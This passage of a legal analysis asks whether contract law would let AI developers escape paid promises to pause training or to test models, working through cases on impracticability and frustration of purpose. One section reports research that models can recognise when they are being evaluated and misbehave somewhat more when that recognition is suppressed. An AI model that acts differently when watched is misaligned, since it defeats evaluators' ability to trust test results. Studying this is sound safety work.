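The price started at 15 cents a pound, of which three cents covered Alcoa's costs other than labour. Those three cents would rise and fall with a government index of wholesale industrial prices. Alcoa designed the formula with help from the economist Alan Greenspan, and both companies checked the index's past behaviour. They expected Alcoa's profit to stay between about one and seven cents a pound. Essex also obtained a ceiling on the whole price, set at 65 per cent of a published market price for aluminium.

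The formula worked until 1973, when oil prices and the cost of controlling pollution pushed up the price of electricity, Alcoa's main expense after labour. By 1978 the index had slightly more than doubled since 1967, while the costs it was supposed to track had risen to almost six times their original level. Alcoa lost about ten cents a pound that year, or $8.6 million in total. Essex paid about 36 cents a pound and resold some of the metal for about 73.

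Judge Hubert Teitelbaum held that Alcoa deserved relief on the grounds of impracticability, frustration of purpose and the companies' shared mistake about the index. Essex argued that Alcoa had accepted the risk by agreeing to a price ceiling without asking for a floor. The judge thought this unlikely, because both companies had taken great care to limit their risks. He thought they had left out a floor because such a large gap seemed too remote to negotiate over. In his view, Alcoa had accepted "a closely calculated risk rather than a limitless one". He distinguished *Publicker* partly because the seller there had signed in 1972, after a large increase in oil prices had given it a warning that Alcoa never had.

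He did not release Alcoa from the contract. Aluminium had become so valuable that cancelling the deal would simply have moved the windfall from Essex to Alcoa. Instead, he set a new price for every pound:

price = the lower of (a) the contract's ceiling and (b) the higher of the original formula price and the price that gave Alcoa a profit of one cent

Part (b) restored the lowest profit the companies had expected Alcoa to make. Part (a) kept the protection Essex had bargained for, even though Alcoa would still lose some money whenever the ceiling applied.

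Other judges have shown little interest in following him. Halpern (1987), in *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability*, found that the decision had little impact in its first seven years and that judges in the most recent cases, including *Carbon County*, ignored it. Some scholars had welcomed a "new spirit" in contract law, but John Dawson called the decision "a lonely monument on a bleak landscape". The appeals judges urged the companies to settle, and they did shortly before the hearing, so no higher court ever ruled on the decision.

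Halpern thinks the new price was the main reason others didn't build on Teitelbaum's ruling. They might have done so if he had only broadened the usual excuses, but he also claimed a power to write terms that neither company had agreed to. Judges would accept that power only if they already saw a contract as a kind of partnership in which each side must share the other's bad luck, and most don't.

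Even if a judge followed *Alcoa*, a developer that had sold a promise to pause would have little reason to expect to be released from it. Alcoa got a higher price but still had to smelt the aluminium, and the developer might similarly get a higher fee for waiting. The developer would also need to show that both sides had tried to keep its losses within a particular range. Alcoa could prove this with a formula, a target profit and years of figures, but a promise to pause until safeguards are ready contains nothing like them.

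### Rivals with cheaper products

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a rival's better technology excuses a company from a contract. Prance (1986), in *Commercial Impracticability*, quotes another professor, Spies, who asked in 1965 what should happen if "technological change debases every expectation" about a buyer's need for the goods. Spies thought the examples in the UCC's comments pointed to more ordinary events, but he had read the private notes of Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter, and believed that Llewellyn wanted the impracticability rule applied as widely as possible. Prance agrees that judges have read it more narrowly than Llewellyn intended. A developer could therefore argue for a broader reading, but even after sixty years few decisions support one.

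Cases about rivals with lower prices are more common, and the best example is *Carbon County*. In 1978 the utility NIPSCO agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for twenty years. The contract set a minimum price, which could rise but not fall. Several years later, neighbouring utilities could sell electricity for less than it cost NIPSCO to generate it from that coal. Indiana's regulator told NIPSCO to buy the cheaper electricity whenever it could, and NIPSCO could not expect permission to pass the cost of the coal on to customers. NIPSCO stopped taking deliveries and pleaded a force majeure clause, impracticability and frustration of purpose.

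Judge Richard Posner rejected all three. He wrote that the regulator had only stopped NIPSCO from making its customers pay for a bad forecast, and had not forbidden it to burn the coal. In an open market, if competitors had found a cheaper way to make electricity, NIPSCO would have had to match their prices and "swallow the excess cost of the coal". NIPSCO had bet that fuel prices would rise, and if they had, it would have had an advantage over those competitors.

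Posner added that a true case of force majeure would have been an order to close a plant because of a safety or pollution hazard. So a utility has an excuse if the government requires it to close a dangerous plant, but not if it abandons a contract because its rivals are cheaper. A developer that wanted to abandon a safety promise to keep up with its rivals would be much closer to the second case.

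The answer does not seem to change when a foreign government helps the rival. SolarWorld, a German solar panel maker, had agreed to buy polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, from Hemlock Semiconductor of Michigan at fixed prices for years. China then subsidised its own producers and the world price collapsed, which left SolarWorld paying far more than its competitors. In 2017 the Sixth Circuit held SolarWorld to the contract, at a cost of nearly $800 million including interest. SolarWorld had accepted the risk that prices would fall, and it made no difference that China had helped cause the fall. The decision is awkward for American AI developers, who often justify their speed by pointing to China.

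A developer could object that all these companies had promised to buy or sell at a set price, whereas it promised to pause, and that nobody makes a safety promise to share out the risk of a changing market. The objection has some force against comment 4, which concerns fixed-price contracts, but less against the Restatement, which applies to contracts of any kind. Even so, a customer that pays for a pause probably wants it to continue when rivals make pausing expensive, just as the school district wanted its milk at the agreed price when milk prices rose.

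Even the pandemic did not make judges much more sympathetic to companies that had lost money. Johnston found that most courts held tenants to their rent. In *Lantino v. Clay* (2020), a federal judge in New York held that lost income did not excuse a business from paying a legal settlement it had agreed to before the state ordered gyms to close.

Tariffs pose a similar problem for importers. A tariff usually makes a sale more expensive but not illegal, so an importer has to explain why this is not just an increased cost under comment 4. The New York judge in *Maple Farms* quoted another official comment, under which government interference is no excuse unless it goes beyond the risk the seller accepted. An importer that signed a fixed-price contract after 2018, when the United States began to raise tariffs on a wide range of goods, would have difficulty showing that a new tariff went beyond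 that risk. A developer would face the same objection if tariffs on computer chips made its promised tests more expensive.

Many companies in trouble renegotiate. The judge in *Iowa Electric* noted that other uranium suppliers and their customers had voluntarily changed their prices. *Northern Ind. Public Serv. v. Colo. Westmoreland, Inc* (N.D. Ind. 1987) records that NIPSCO began renegotiating its contracts with a different coal supplier after the regulator refused to let the utility earn a return on $52 million of its investment. A bank might well accept a shorter pause in exchange for a lower price, but it could also refuse.

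### Must the event be unforeseeable?

Judges disagree about whether a foreseeable event can excuse a company. In *Eastern Air Lines*, the judge held that it never can under the UCC, because the party it hurts "might have protected himself in his contract". Wars, nationalisations and embargoes had disrupted the oil trade for years, so Gulf would have lost even if it had proved great hardship. Wirtz quotes a Nevada court that applied much the same rule in 1971, refusing the defence to anyone who should have foreseen the problem and provided for it.

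The D.C. Circuit had taken a more lenient view in the Suez case, where it held that a company can know about a risk without agreeing to bear it. The Restatement agrees. Under comment b to section 261, the parties may have assumed that an event would not happen even if it was foreseeable or one of them foresaw it. Judge Teitelbaum preferred this approach in *Alcoa* but did not need it, because he had already found that nobody could have foreseen so large a gap between the index and the costs.

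The text of the UCC supports the gentler view. Prance points out that "unforeseeable" appears nowhere in section 2-615 and "unforeseen" appears only in the comments. But in Walt's account, judges now mostly ask what the parties could have foreseen rather than what they assumed. This is understandable, because a judge can check old newspapers to see whether people expected an oil crisis, but has no such record of what two companies assumed without saying so.

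Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. In 1973 anyone could have predicted that costs would rise, but almost nobody would have predicted that uranium would cost seven times as much by 1977. The Iowa judge did not blame Atlas for missing the scale of the increases, but still held that it could have protected itself against some of the risk. Teitelbaum gave much more weight to the size of the change. He granted relief because the result was far outside the range that both companies had thought likely. So a company that expected trouble, but much less than it got, might lose under the Iowa judge's approach and win under Teitelbaum's.

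### Who could have borne the risk more cheaply?

Posner had developed a different test in a 1977 article with Andrew Rosenfield. They assumed that both parties want to keep the contract's total cost as low as possible, and would therefore assign each risk to whoever can handle it more cheaply. That may be the party better able to prevent the problem or, if nobody can prevent it, the party better able to insure against it or spread the loss. Under their test, a judge should excuse the party that made the promise only if the other party was better able to bear the risk.

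Posner used this reasoning again in *Carbon County*, with the example of a farmer who has sold a crop to a grain elevator before blight destroys it. The farmer has a strong incentive to prevent blight, so any blight that strikes is probably unavoidable. The elevator buys from many farmers and can absorb the loss of one crop more easily. Courts ordinarily excuse the farmer. By contrast, the judge in *Iowa Electric* thought Atlas was better able than its customer to predict how inflation would affect the uranium industry, and had spread its losses among other buyers.

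The test explains some of the results, but few people have adopted it. Wirtz says the article "has not been influential". Halpern argues that an approach built on efficiency fails partly because of the limits of what courts can do and partly because it neglects other values. A judge would need to know what insurance cost years earlier, how much each company knew and how badly a loss would hurt it, which the companies themselves might not have known. Gergen points to further economic criticism of the whole doctrine, including by Douglas Baird. Walt wants an explicit principle of justice for dividing the loss, since a judge can't determine who ought to pay just from knowing that costs have risen.

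For a promise between a developer and a bank, the test mostly favours the bank. A developer can't stop its rivals, but it knows more about their progress than a bank does. It can save money for a pause, spread its income over several products or charge more for the promise. If the model came late, the bank could perhaps buy a different one, much as the grain elevator could buy other crops. But buying another model helps only with a late delivery. If the developer wants to skip the safety test and deliver an unsafe model early, the bank would face the danger it had paid to avoid.

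The developer would have a better argument if it had made the promise to a government. A government can regulate the other companies, so it can do more than any developer to prevent a reckless race. If the government had bargained for one company's pause and then done nothing about the rest, that company could plausibly argue the government was the better party to bear the risk. But Posner would not have used his test to override the contract. In *Carbon County* he held that the excuses "have no place" when the parties have explicitly assigned a risk to one of them.

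### Did developers expect the race?

Developers foresaw competition. OpenAI wrote about a race in its 2018 Charter, Anthropic did so in its 2023 policy, and both had published competitor clauses by April 2025. Under the strict rule in *Eastern Air Lines*, a frontier developer that signed a contract after any of these dates and later cited competition as an excuse for breaking it would almost certainly lose.

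The developer would probably lose under the gentler rule too. The D.C. Circuit made allowances for parties that are too busy to deal with every risk or can't agree on how to do so. A developer that already has a competitor clause in its own policy would struggle to argue that it was too busy to think of one. If it asked the bank for such a clause and the bank refused, that suggests the developer accepted the risk by signing anyway.

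The developer might argue instead that its published clause proves it never meant to accept the risk, since a bank that had read the policy would have known that the developer's restraint depended on what its rivals did. That argument is reasonable if the contract refers to the policy, but then the developer should rely on the clause itself and meet its conditions. If the contract omits the clause and has a term making it the whole agreement, a judge could fairly conclude that the bank had bought a firmer promise than the published one.

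A more promising reply is that the race everyone expected has turned out to be faster than anyone expected. Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development. A developer that in 2023 promised a long pause could say it had expected to fall behind by one model, not several. This is Alcoa's argument about magnitude, and it has some merit because a six-month delay puts a developer much further behind when rivals improve their models every few weeks than when they do so once a year.

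But Alcoa could prove what range of profit the two companies had expected. The developer would have to prove that both it and the bank had assumed a particular rate of progress, and its case would be weaker because OpenAI had publicly described a race too fast for safety precautions as early as 2018. The developer might also have contributed to the faster pace. Atlas lost at first because it could not show how much of the increase in its costs came from outside events and how much from its own decisions to profit from a rising market. A frontier developer that uses its own models to build better ones, and releases them as fast as it can, would have to separate its contribution to the race from everyone else's. A small developer that had only watched the leaders accelerate would find this easier.

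A developer would also struggle to claim that it never imagined a rival abandoning every safeguard. Developers wrote their competitor clauses for almost exactly that situation, and Anthropic's 2023 policy even provided for a reckless rogue state. Moreover, Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and two months later its main American rivals promised in the White House accord to monitor and audit their models. They may break that promise, but a developer can't use the collapse of everyone else's safeguards as an excuse before it happens. Even then, a rival's carelessness would not make the developer's own tests more expensive.

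## Is it harder to escape a duty to pause than a duty to test?

A binding duty to pause would usually be harder to escape than a binding duty to test, because a developer can always pause by leaving a model untrained or unreleased. Testing requires a method that works and people able to apply it, and the developer could lack either.

In the classic cases, such as the burnt music hall, something prevented the party from doing what it had promised. A rival's new model makes pausing less attractive, because the developer loses customers and market position while it waits, but it doesn't prevent the developer from pausing.

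The Restatement gives the developer some support. Under comment d to section 261, performance can be impracticable because of "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury, or loss" to a party. "Loss" is broader than "expense" and could include forgone profit, which an economist would say hurts a company as much as spending the same amount. But Walt found that judges ordinarily look for a large out-of-pocket loss.

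### Promises not to do something

Courts seem to have rarely applied impracticability to a bare promise not to do something, so the best guides are cases about exclusive deals, promises not to compete and restrictions on land.

In 2011 Go New York Tours, which runs sightseeing buses, gave Vector Media the exclusive right to sell and place advertising on them. In August 2019 Vector obtained an injunction, a court order that held the bus company to the agreement while a lawsuit between them continued. The pandemic then cut the bus company's revenue and fleet, and it asked the judge to lift the order. Borrok (2020), in *Vector Media, LLC v Go N.Y. Tours Inc*, refused. The bus company admitted that it could still lawfully run buses, and lower revenue did not excuse it from the agreement. The contract already adjusted the payments for a smaller fleet, so the parties had planned for that possibility.

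Six days later, the Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the original injunction in *Vector Media, LLC v Go New York Tours Inc* (2020), partly because the parties had agreed in their contract that a breach would justify one. Courts have long been more willing to forbid an act than to supervise one. In 1852 an English judge enforced the soprano Johanna Wagner's promise not to sing for a rival London theatre, although he could not make her sing for the one that had hired her. A developer that sold a promise to pause could therefore face an order to stop training as well as a claim for money.

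Landowners who promised not to build shops or offices have made an argument much like the developer's. A 1959 deed restricted some land near Charlottesville, Virginia, to housing. The road beside it then grew from two lanes to eight or ten, and shopping centres and hotels were built along it. Wendell Wood wanted to build offices on four lots facing the road. He complained that the restriction left some of the lots useful only as open space, because a separate rule denied any homes there access to the road. Carrico (2004), in *River Heights v. Batten*, replied that the effect on the land's value was "of slight if any consequence". A Virginia court will lift such a restriction only if changes are "so radical as practically to destroy" the restriction's essential purposes. The Oklahoma court in *Van Meter v. Manion* similarly held that an owner can't break a restriction merely because a lot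 would be worth more for business.

These are property cases with their own rule about changed conditions, so they would not bind a judge interpreting a developer's contract. But Wood's neighbours were making money by doing what he could not, and a pausing developer would complain of the same thing.

A party that promises not to compete also can't assume that the other side has promised to keep competitors away. In 1986, a car body shop in West Nyack, New York, signed a lease in which it agreed not to compete with the services of other tenants in the complex. The landlord later rented space there to another body shop, which drove the first one out of business. The first shop stopped paying rent and argued that the landlord had frustrated the purpose of the lease. In *Rockland Development Associates v. Richlou Auto Body, Inc* (1991), New York's Appellate Division noted that only the tenant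 had promised not to compete, and it refused to read a matching promise by the landlord into the lease. A developer that sells a pause to a government would have the same problem if the government hadn't promised to restrain the developer's rivals.

Legal compulsion is different because it can excuse a broken promise. Under the old English rule in *Brewster v Kitchell*, if someone promises not to do a lawful act and Parliament later compels them to do it, the promise ends. In *Baily v. De Crespigny* (1869), a landlord had promised that neither he nor later owners would build on a neighbouring plot. A railway company used its statutory powers to take the plot and build a station on it, and the court excused the landlord. American courts don't always require a formal order. *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)* summarises *Harriscom v. Harris* (1993), in which the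 US government's informal requirements against all sales to Iran were enough to excuse a radio manufacturer from its contract with a distributor.

A developer might do better to argue that the promise is unenforceable. Courts can refuse to enforce an agreement that restrains trade unreasonably, and California, where several leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most employees' promises not to compete. For agreements between businesses, the state's Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test of reasonableness in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020). A pause with a defined end that a public body buys for safety reasons would probably pass that test. Still, a developer could at least make this argument against a pause, which it could hardly do against a promise to run tests.

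### A hypothetical $200 million pause

Suppose a public body pays a developer $200 million. In return, the developer promises not to train any model above a set scale until its safeguards have passed an independent evaluation. Before the safeguards pass, a rival releases a stronger model. The developer expects them to need four more months to pass, and estimates that waiting will cost it $900 million in sales. It asks a court to excuse it from the promise.

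The developer can point to the rival's release of the model, which happened after the parties signed and which the developer did not cause. But the developer may be to blame for the delay. If it needs four more months because it gave the evaluator access late, a judge could say that it brought much of the loss on itself.

The claim fails most clearly on the basic assumption requirement. The developer presumably asked for as much as $200 million because it expected to lose sales to rivals while it waited, so both sides must have had rivals in mind. The result could change if the contract stated that the parties assumed the named rivals would observe the same limit. The developer could then argue, with some force, that both sides had taken the rivals' restraint for granted.

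The developer would also struggle to show enough hardship. The $900 million is revenue, and if serving those customers would have cost $400 million, the developer is giving up $500 million in profit. Some customers may only postpone their purchases. The sum is two and a half times what the public body paid, but a judge might compare it with the developer's whole business. If the developer sells $30 billion of services a year, the lost sales are 3 per cent of its revenue. A small developer that would go bankrupt within the four months would attract more sympathy, although under the Restatement a party bears the risk of its own finances.

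Finally, the developer accepted the risk by taking the money without asking for a competitor clause. A court won't add a promise that the other side never made, as the West Nyack body shop case shows. If the public body had promised to hold the rival to the same limit and then failed to, the developer could claim a breach and might not need an excuse.

Two other facts could help the developer. One is a law or government demand that compelled it to train the larger model. The other is danger to the public, because under comment d performance can also be impracticable if it creates a risk of injury to others out of proportion to what it achieves. Suppose criminals were using the rival's model to shut down hospitals, and only a larger model could stop them. The developer would have to prove that neither its existing models nor anyone else could stop the attacks. A judge might then excuse it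 because of the threat to the hospitals, but not because of the $900 million.

The developer might not wait even if it lost the argument. If the court only made it return the $200 million, it could break the promise and still be $300 million better off. The public body would therefore want an injunction, as Vector did.

### Slow and expensive tests

Developers complain that testing takes too long and costs too much, that no suitable evaluator is available, or that no valid test exists. Only a lack of suitable evaluators or of a valid test resembles impracticability.

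Testing has come under time pressure. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that newer models came out before the studies were finished.

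A slow test is still possible, and it usually seems slow because of the release date the developer chose. The developer can fairly say, though, that the test may be out of date when it finishes. In the New Jersey neon sign case, which Open Casebook reproduces, the judge relied on *United States v. Spearin*, a 1918 Supreme Court decision. Under *Spearin*, someone who agrees to do a possible thing for a fixed sum is not excused or owed extra pay because of unforeseen difficulties. If a bank pays for a two-month evaluation and the developer finds that a proper one takes five months, the developer owes the bank the longer evaluation and perhaps damages for the delay.

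### When no evaluator is available

If the only people who can run a test are unavailable, the developer has a better argument for being excused, but it depends on whom the contract names. Under section 262 of the Restatement, if performance requires a particular person, the parties ordinarily assume that the person will remain alive and able to do it. The law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows the limits of this idea with an example. Andy promises to drive Anne to a football stadium for ten dollars, but half an hour before he is due to collect her, someone smashes into his car. He must still get her there, even if a taxi costs him far more than ten dollars. If he had agreed to take her in his own car, he would have an excuse.

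A promise that "an independent laboratory" will test a model is like a promise to get Anne to the stadium. If one laboratory becomes unavailable, the developer must look for another, even a more expensive one. A promise that METR will test the model is more like a promise to use Andy's car. If METR closed, the developer might have an excuse, unless it had named METR only as an example of a suitable evaluator. The developer would have no excuse if METR withdrew because the developer refused to give it adequate access.

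Even a good excuse may not allow the developer to skip testing altogether. Under comment d, a party is expected to make reasonable efforts to overcome obstacles before it calls them insurmountable. For goods, section 2-614 of the UCC requires a seller to offer a commercially reasonable substitute when the agreed method of delivery becomes impracticable, and the buyer must accept it. Chest of Books' *Discharge By Impossibility Of Performance Part 2* gives an older rule that if a contract lets a party choose between two ways of performing and one becomes impossible, the party must use the other. A developer that had promised either an outside evaluation or a government one would therefore still need the government evaluation if the outside evaluator closed.

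An evaluator may also be busy for only a few months. Early in the pandemic, when many businesses expected to reopen, Seyfarth's *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration* (2020) drew attention to the Restatement's rule on temporary obstacles. Borrok cited an example from 1920, a New York decision that war had only suspended a contract until peace.

A developer that promises to test an AI model before release has two duties: to run the test, and to hold the model back until the test is done. If the evaluator is unavailable until June, the developer can't be at fault for failing to test in April, but it can still wait. To justify releasing the model in April, it would have to argue that the bank wanted an untested model then more than a tested one in June, which is unlikely if the bank paid for the test.

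### When no valid test exists

Evaluators have a deeper problem with models that can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well during the test and badly afterwards, so a good result would reveal little. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and ordinary conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but doesn't prove that it would change its behaviour.

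Later that year, Anthropic found evidence that bears more closely on that point in its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often said that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo thought that without substantial further experiments it could not learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

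Whether a developer can claim that testing is impossible depends largely on what it promised. If it agreed to run a named set of tests, it can run them, however little they reveal, but if it agreed to establish reliably that a model won't deceive its users, it may have promised something nobody can do. On Apollo's view, a method might still work with more time, in which case the problem is again that testing is slow. Anthropic's technique of suppressing the signals might also be a partial substitute. A judge would probably expect the developer to try such methods before claiming that testing was impossible.

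If no valid method existed when the parties signed, the developer would rely on a different rule. *Original and supervening impossibility of performance*, in the legal encyclopedia Am Jur 2d, distinguishes between a promise that was impossible from the outset and one that became impossible later, and the Restatement recognises both. Under section 266, a duty never arises if a fact that existed at signing makes performance impracticable through no fault of the party who promised it. That party must have had no reason to know of the fact, and the parties must have assumed that it did not exist.

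A developer that signed a contract in early 2023 could plausibly say it had no reason to expect models to recognise tests. This argument is much weaker for later contracts. In March 2024, an Anthropic employee described how Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, had remarked that the sentence might be a test. A frontier developer that signed after the research of 2025 could hardly claim ignorance, especially if it had published some of that research.

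The developer might instead argue that testing worked when it signed the contract but stopped working when its next model learned to recognise the tests. That would be a new event, but it would result from the developer's own training. If the contract covered future models, the bank could reply that the developer knew they would be more capable and had promised to test them anyway.

### The computer that Wegematic could not build

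The case of Wegematic, which advertised a "truly revolutionary" computer, shows how a court might treat a developer that promised a test it could not invent. In June 1956 the Federal Reserve Board invited five companies to offer it a computer and stressed early delivery. Wegematic offered to deliver the ALWAC 800 within nine months. The Board ordered $231,800 worth of components. The order set damages of $100 for each day of delay and allowed the Board to buy a replacement at Wegematic's expense.

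Wegematic postponed delivery from June 1957 to October, then "possibly into 1959", and offered an older machine in the meantime. In October 1957 it gave up and asked to cancel the contract without paying damages. The Board rented an IBM computer and sued. Wegematic said fixing its design would take one to two years and cost $1 million to $1.5 million, with success likely but not certain.

Friendly (1966), in *United States of America v. Wegematic Corporation*, rejected the excuse and upheld an award of $235,806, including $179,450 for the extra cost of the IBM machine. Most of the rest was for delay. He held that Wegematic bore the risk of the breakthrough because the Board had asked for a machine, not a development programme. Any manufacturer that wanted to avoid the risk could have used well-known contract language.

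He also doubted that the repair was impracticable. The redesign would have cost several times the price of the Board's order, but he compared it with everything Wegematic had hoped to earn from the ALWAC 800. Just twenty-five machines at IBM's price would have brought in more than $10 million. By the same reasoning, if a developer had to spend $50 million inventing a better test for a model it meant to sell to thousands of customers, it would have to compare that sum with the revenue it expected from all of them, not just with one bank's fee.

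*Government Contracts* (1967), a Michigan Law Review note, lists three factors against Wegematic besides its sales pitch: the agreed damages for delay, the Board's right to buy elsewhere, and the thin evidence that performance was really impracticable. A developer would have a stronger case than Wegematic if it had warned the bank that its test was experimental and had not agreed to pay damages for delay or to let the bank buy elsewhere.

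It would also matter who designed the test. Cuneo and Crowell, in an article on government contracts, quote a ruling that an experienced contractor who agrees to make something nobody has made before, for a fixed price, takes the risk that it is impossible if the contract specifies only the result. In *Spearin*, by contrast, the government had supplied the plans for a dry dock, and the Supreme Court held it responsible when part of the plans proved inadequate. So if a government dictated every step of an evaluation and those steps could not work, the developer could reasonably blame the government. A developer that promised to find its own way of detecting deception would be closer to Wegematic.

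If the developer with the $200 million contract discovered that no valid evaluation of its safeguards existed, it would be worse off than one that had promised only to test. The missing evaluation might excuse a company from testing, but this developer had promised to wait until its safeguards passed. Under section 271 of the Restatement, a court can excuse a condition that has become impracticable to meet only if a party would otherwise forfeit what it had earned and the condition isn't a material part of the exchange. The public body paid mainly to prevent larger training runs before the safeguards passed, so the developer would probably have to keep waiting or negotiate a release.

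## Does a rival's progress defeat the purpose of a pause?

Developers who defend dropping a pause commitment argue that a pause by one company would be useless, or even harmful, while others carried on. They rarely claim that they could not pause. In the introduction to version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic argues that for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It adds that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

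Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, thinks that if one company paused alone, some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He expects that a company that paused and tried to raise the alarm would look deluded in the current political climate. He also thinks a company near the front can call for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

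Frustration of purpose fits this argument better than impracticability, because the developer isn't complaining that pausing is too hard. Frustration excuses a party that could still perform when an event has destroyed the point of the contract for that party. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, Traynor (1944) wrote for the California Supreme Court that frustration "is not a form of impossibility", even when impossibility is defined to include extreme impracticability.

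### The cancelled coronation

The doctrine comes from the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). In June 1902, C. S. Henry saw a notice at Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall, in London, offering its windows for watching Edward VII's coronation processions. He agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms during the day on 26 and 27 June, and paid £25 in advance. The rest was due on 24 June, but that morning it was announced that the processions would not take place on those days because the king was seriously ill. Krell sued for the other £50 and lost.

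Henry could still have used the flat for the two days, and the letters that formed the contract did not mention the coronation. But the judges considered the notice in the window and what Krell's housekeeper had told Henry, and concluded that both sides had treated the procession as the foundation of the contract.

Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted this with hiring a cab to Epsom on Derby Day for a specially high fare of £10. If the race is called off, the passenger still has to pay. The race is the passenger's reason for going, but any cab would do, and the cabman has agreed only to drive to Epsom. The passenger could also insist on making the trip anyway and tell the cabman that "you have nothing to do with the purpose for which I hired the cab".

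Under the modern American rule, in section 265 of the Restatement, a party's remaining duties end if its "principal purpose is substantially frustrated without his fault" by an event that the contract's basic assumptions ruled out. Jones (1991), in *Karl Wendt Farm Equipment Co Inc v. International Harvester Co*, quotes the official comment, which requires the purpose to be "so completely the basis of the contract" that both parties understand the deal would make little sense without it. The party must also have lost more than it could fairly be said to have risked, so a smaller profit, or even a loss, is not enough by itself.

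*Lloyd* shows how strictly judges apply this. In August 1941 William Murphy took a five-year lease on a site in Beverly Hills that allowed little except selling new cars and petrol. After the United States entered the war, the government stopped sales of new cars, then allowed sales to the armed forces and other priority buyers. The landlords offered to let Murphy use the site for any lawful business, sublet it, or pay less rent if he could not make a profit. He left anyway in March 1942.

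Traynor held that Murphy still owed the rent. An experienced car dealer could have foreseen the restrictions, since customers were already rushing to buy ahead of them. The lease also still had value, since Murphy was selling new cars at another address and the landlords soon found new tenants for the site. The government had only restricted Murphy's use of the site. Traynor contrasted this with an earlier case in which the tenant could use the premises only as a saloon, and Prohibition destroyed the purpose of the lease by making that illegal.

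Judges also tend to describe a contract's purpose broadly, which makes it harder to show that the purpose was defeated. Schwartz (2022), in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19*, gives the example of a Philadelphia company that had agreed to buy Canadian lamb pelts before the US government banned their import. The company thought the ban had defeated the deal's purpose, but the court held that it could sell the pelts in other countries. Schwartz found that courts had rejected almost every frustration claim based on the pandemic. The exception was a Massachusetts café, which a judge excused from rent while the state banned indoor service.

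### What is a pause for?

A rival can defeat the purpose of a pause only if that purpose depends on what rivals do. Suppose a public body pays a developer to stop training larger models because it wants to keep the total risk from AI low. If other companies then train the same models with worse safeguards, the public body may get very little for its money. But if it wants to make sure that this developer doesn't cause a catastrophe, the pause works however fast the others go, just as one person's promise not to drive drunk still serves its purpose when other people drive drunk.

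A pause could also be meant as a warning. Williams and Freund think one could have spurred action on the collective problem, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. A rival's progress doesn't defeat this purpose, and may make the warning more urgent. The warning could still fail if its audience refuses to listen, as Karnofsky expects. He may be right about the present climate, but he allows that a lone pause could be a good idea in future, depending partly on the politics and on how convincing the evidence of danger is.

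Karnofsky also says that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped design in 2023. He mainly wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The prospect of having to pause can make a company build safeguards sooner even if it never pauses, and a rival's progress doesn't defeat that purpose either.

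The wording of a commitment is the best evidence of its purpose. Anthropic concedes that its old policy aimed to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If a judge treated that policy as a contract, the company could hardly argue that its rivals' restraint had been the basis of the contract, though the competitor clause it added in 2024 gives that argument some support.

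The pause in the Seoul commitments likewise concerns the risk from each company's own models. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is different because its pledge was meant to prevent a race. If OpenAI stopped competing with a careful rival but a reckless third company kept racing, OpenAI could plausibly say that stopping had lost much of its purpose.

Anthropic's current policy makes the industry-wide purpose explicit. The company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. That duty lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so if a rival catches up, the duty ends by its own terms and the company doesn't need an excuse to proceed.

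*Krell* suggests that if a contract doesn't state its purpose, a judge would look for it in the circumstances. A developer would have a stronger case if the public body had announced the deal as the first step in a general slowdown and had said during negotiations that it expected the other companies to join. The case would be weaker if the body had approached only that developer because of a dangerous fault in its models.

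### How much good would a lone pause still do?

Even if the purpose is to reduce total risk, the developer must show that its pause has become almost worthless. Suppose that each of five developers independently creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If one developer stops creating any risk and the other four don't change, the total falls to about 3.9 per cent. Most of the risk remains, but the pause still has real value, and Murphy lost his case because the same was true of his lease.

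In this example, the pause would become useless if the other four responded by taking enough extra risk that each created about a 1.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they took more risk than that, the pause would do harm. The developer might also argue that its safety research was protecting everyone, and that it needs the most advanced models and the income from them to continue that research. These arguments are reasonable, and if they are correct, the developer has a stronger complaint than Henry, whose rooms were merely useless to him. But it would have to prove them with evidence about particular rivals and particular research, and it could probably continue some of its safety work on existing models during a pause.

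If the developer loosens its safeguards to match a careless company's speed, it becomes less careful itself, so the world gains less from having it near the front.

### Whose purpose has failed?

A more basic problem for the developer is that frustration normally protects the other side. Schwartz explains that impossibility usually helps the party that has to supply goods or services, while frustration helps the party that has to pay for them. Henry was paying for a view and didn't get one. In the earlier example of a $200 million pause, the public body is paying and the developer is supplying the restraint. If a rival's progress makes that restraint worthless, the public body might be able to stop paying. But the developer entered the deal to get $200 million, and the rival's progress hasn't made that money less valuable.

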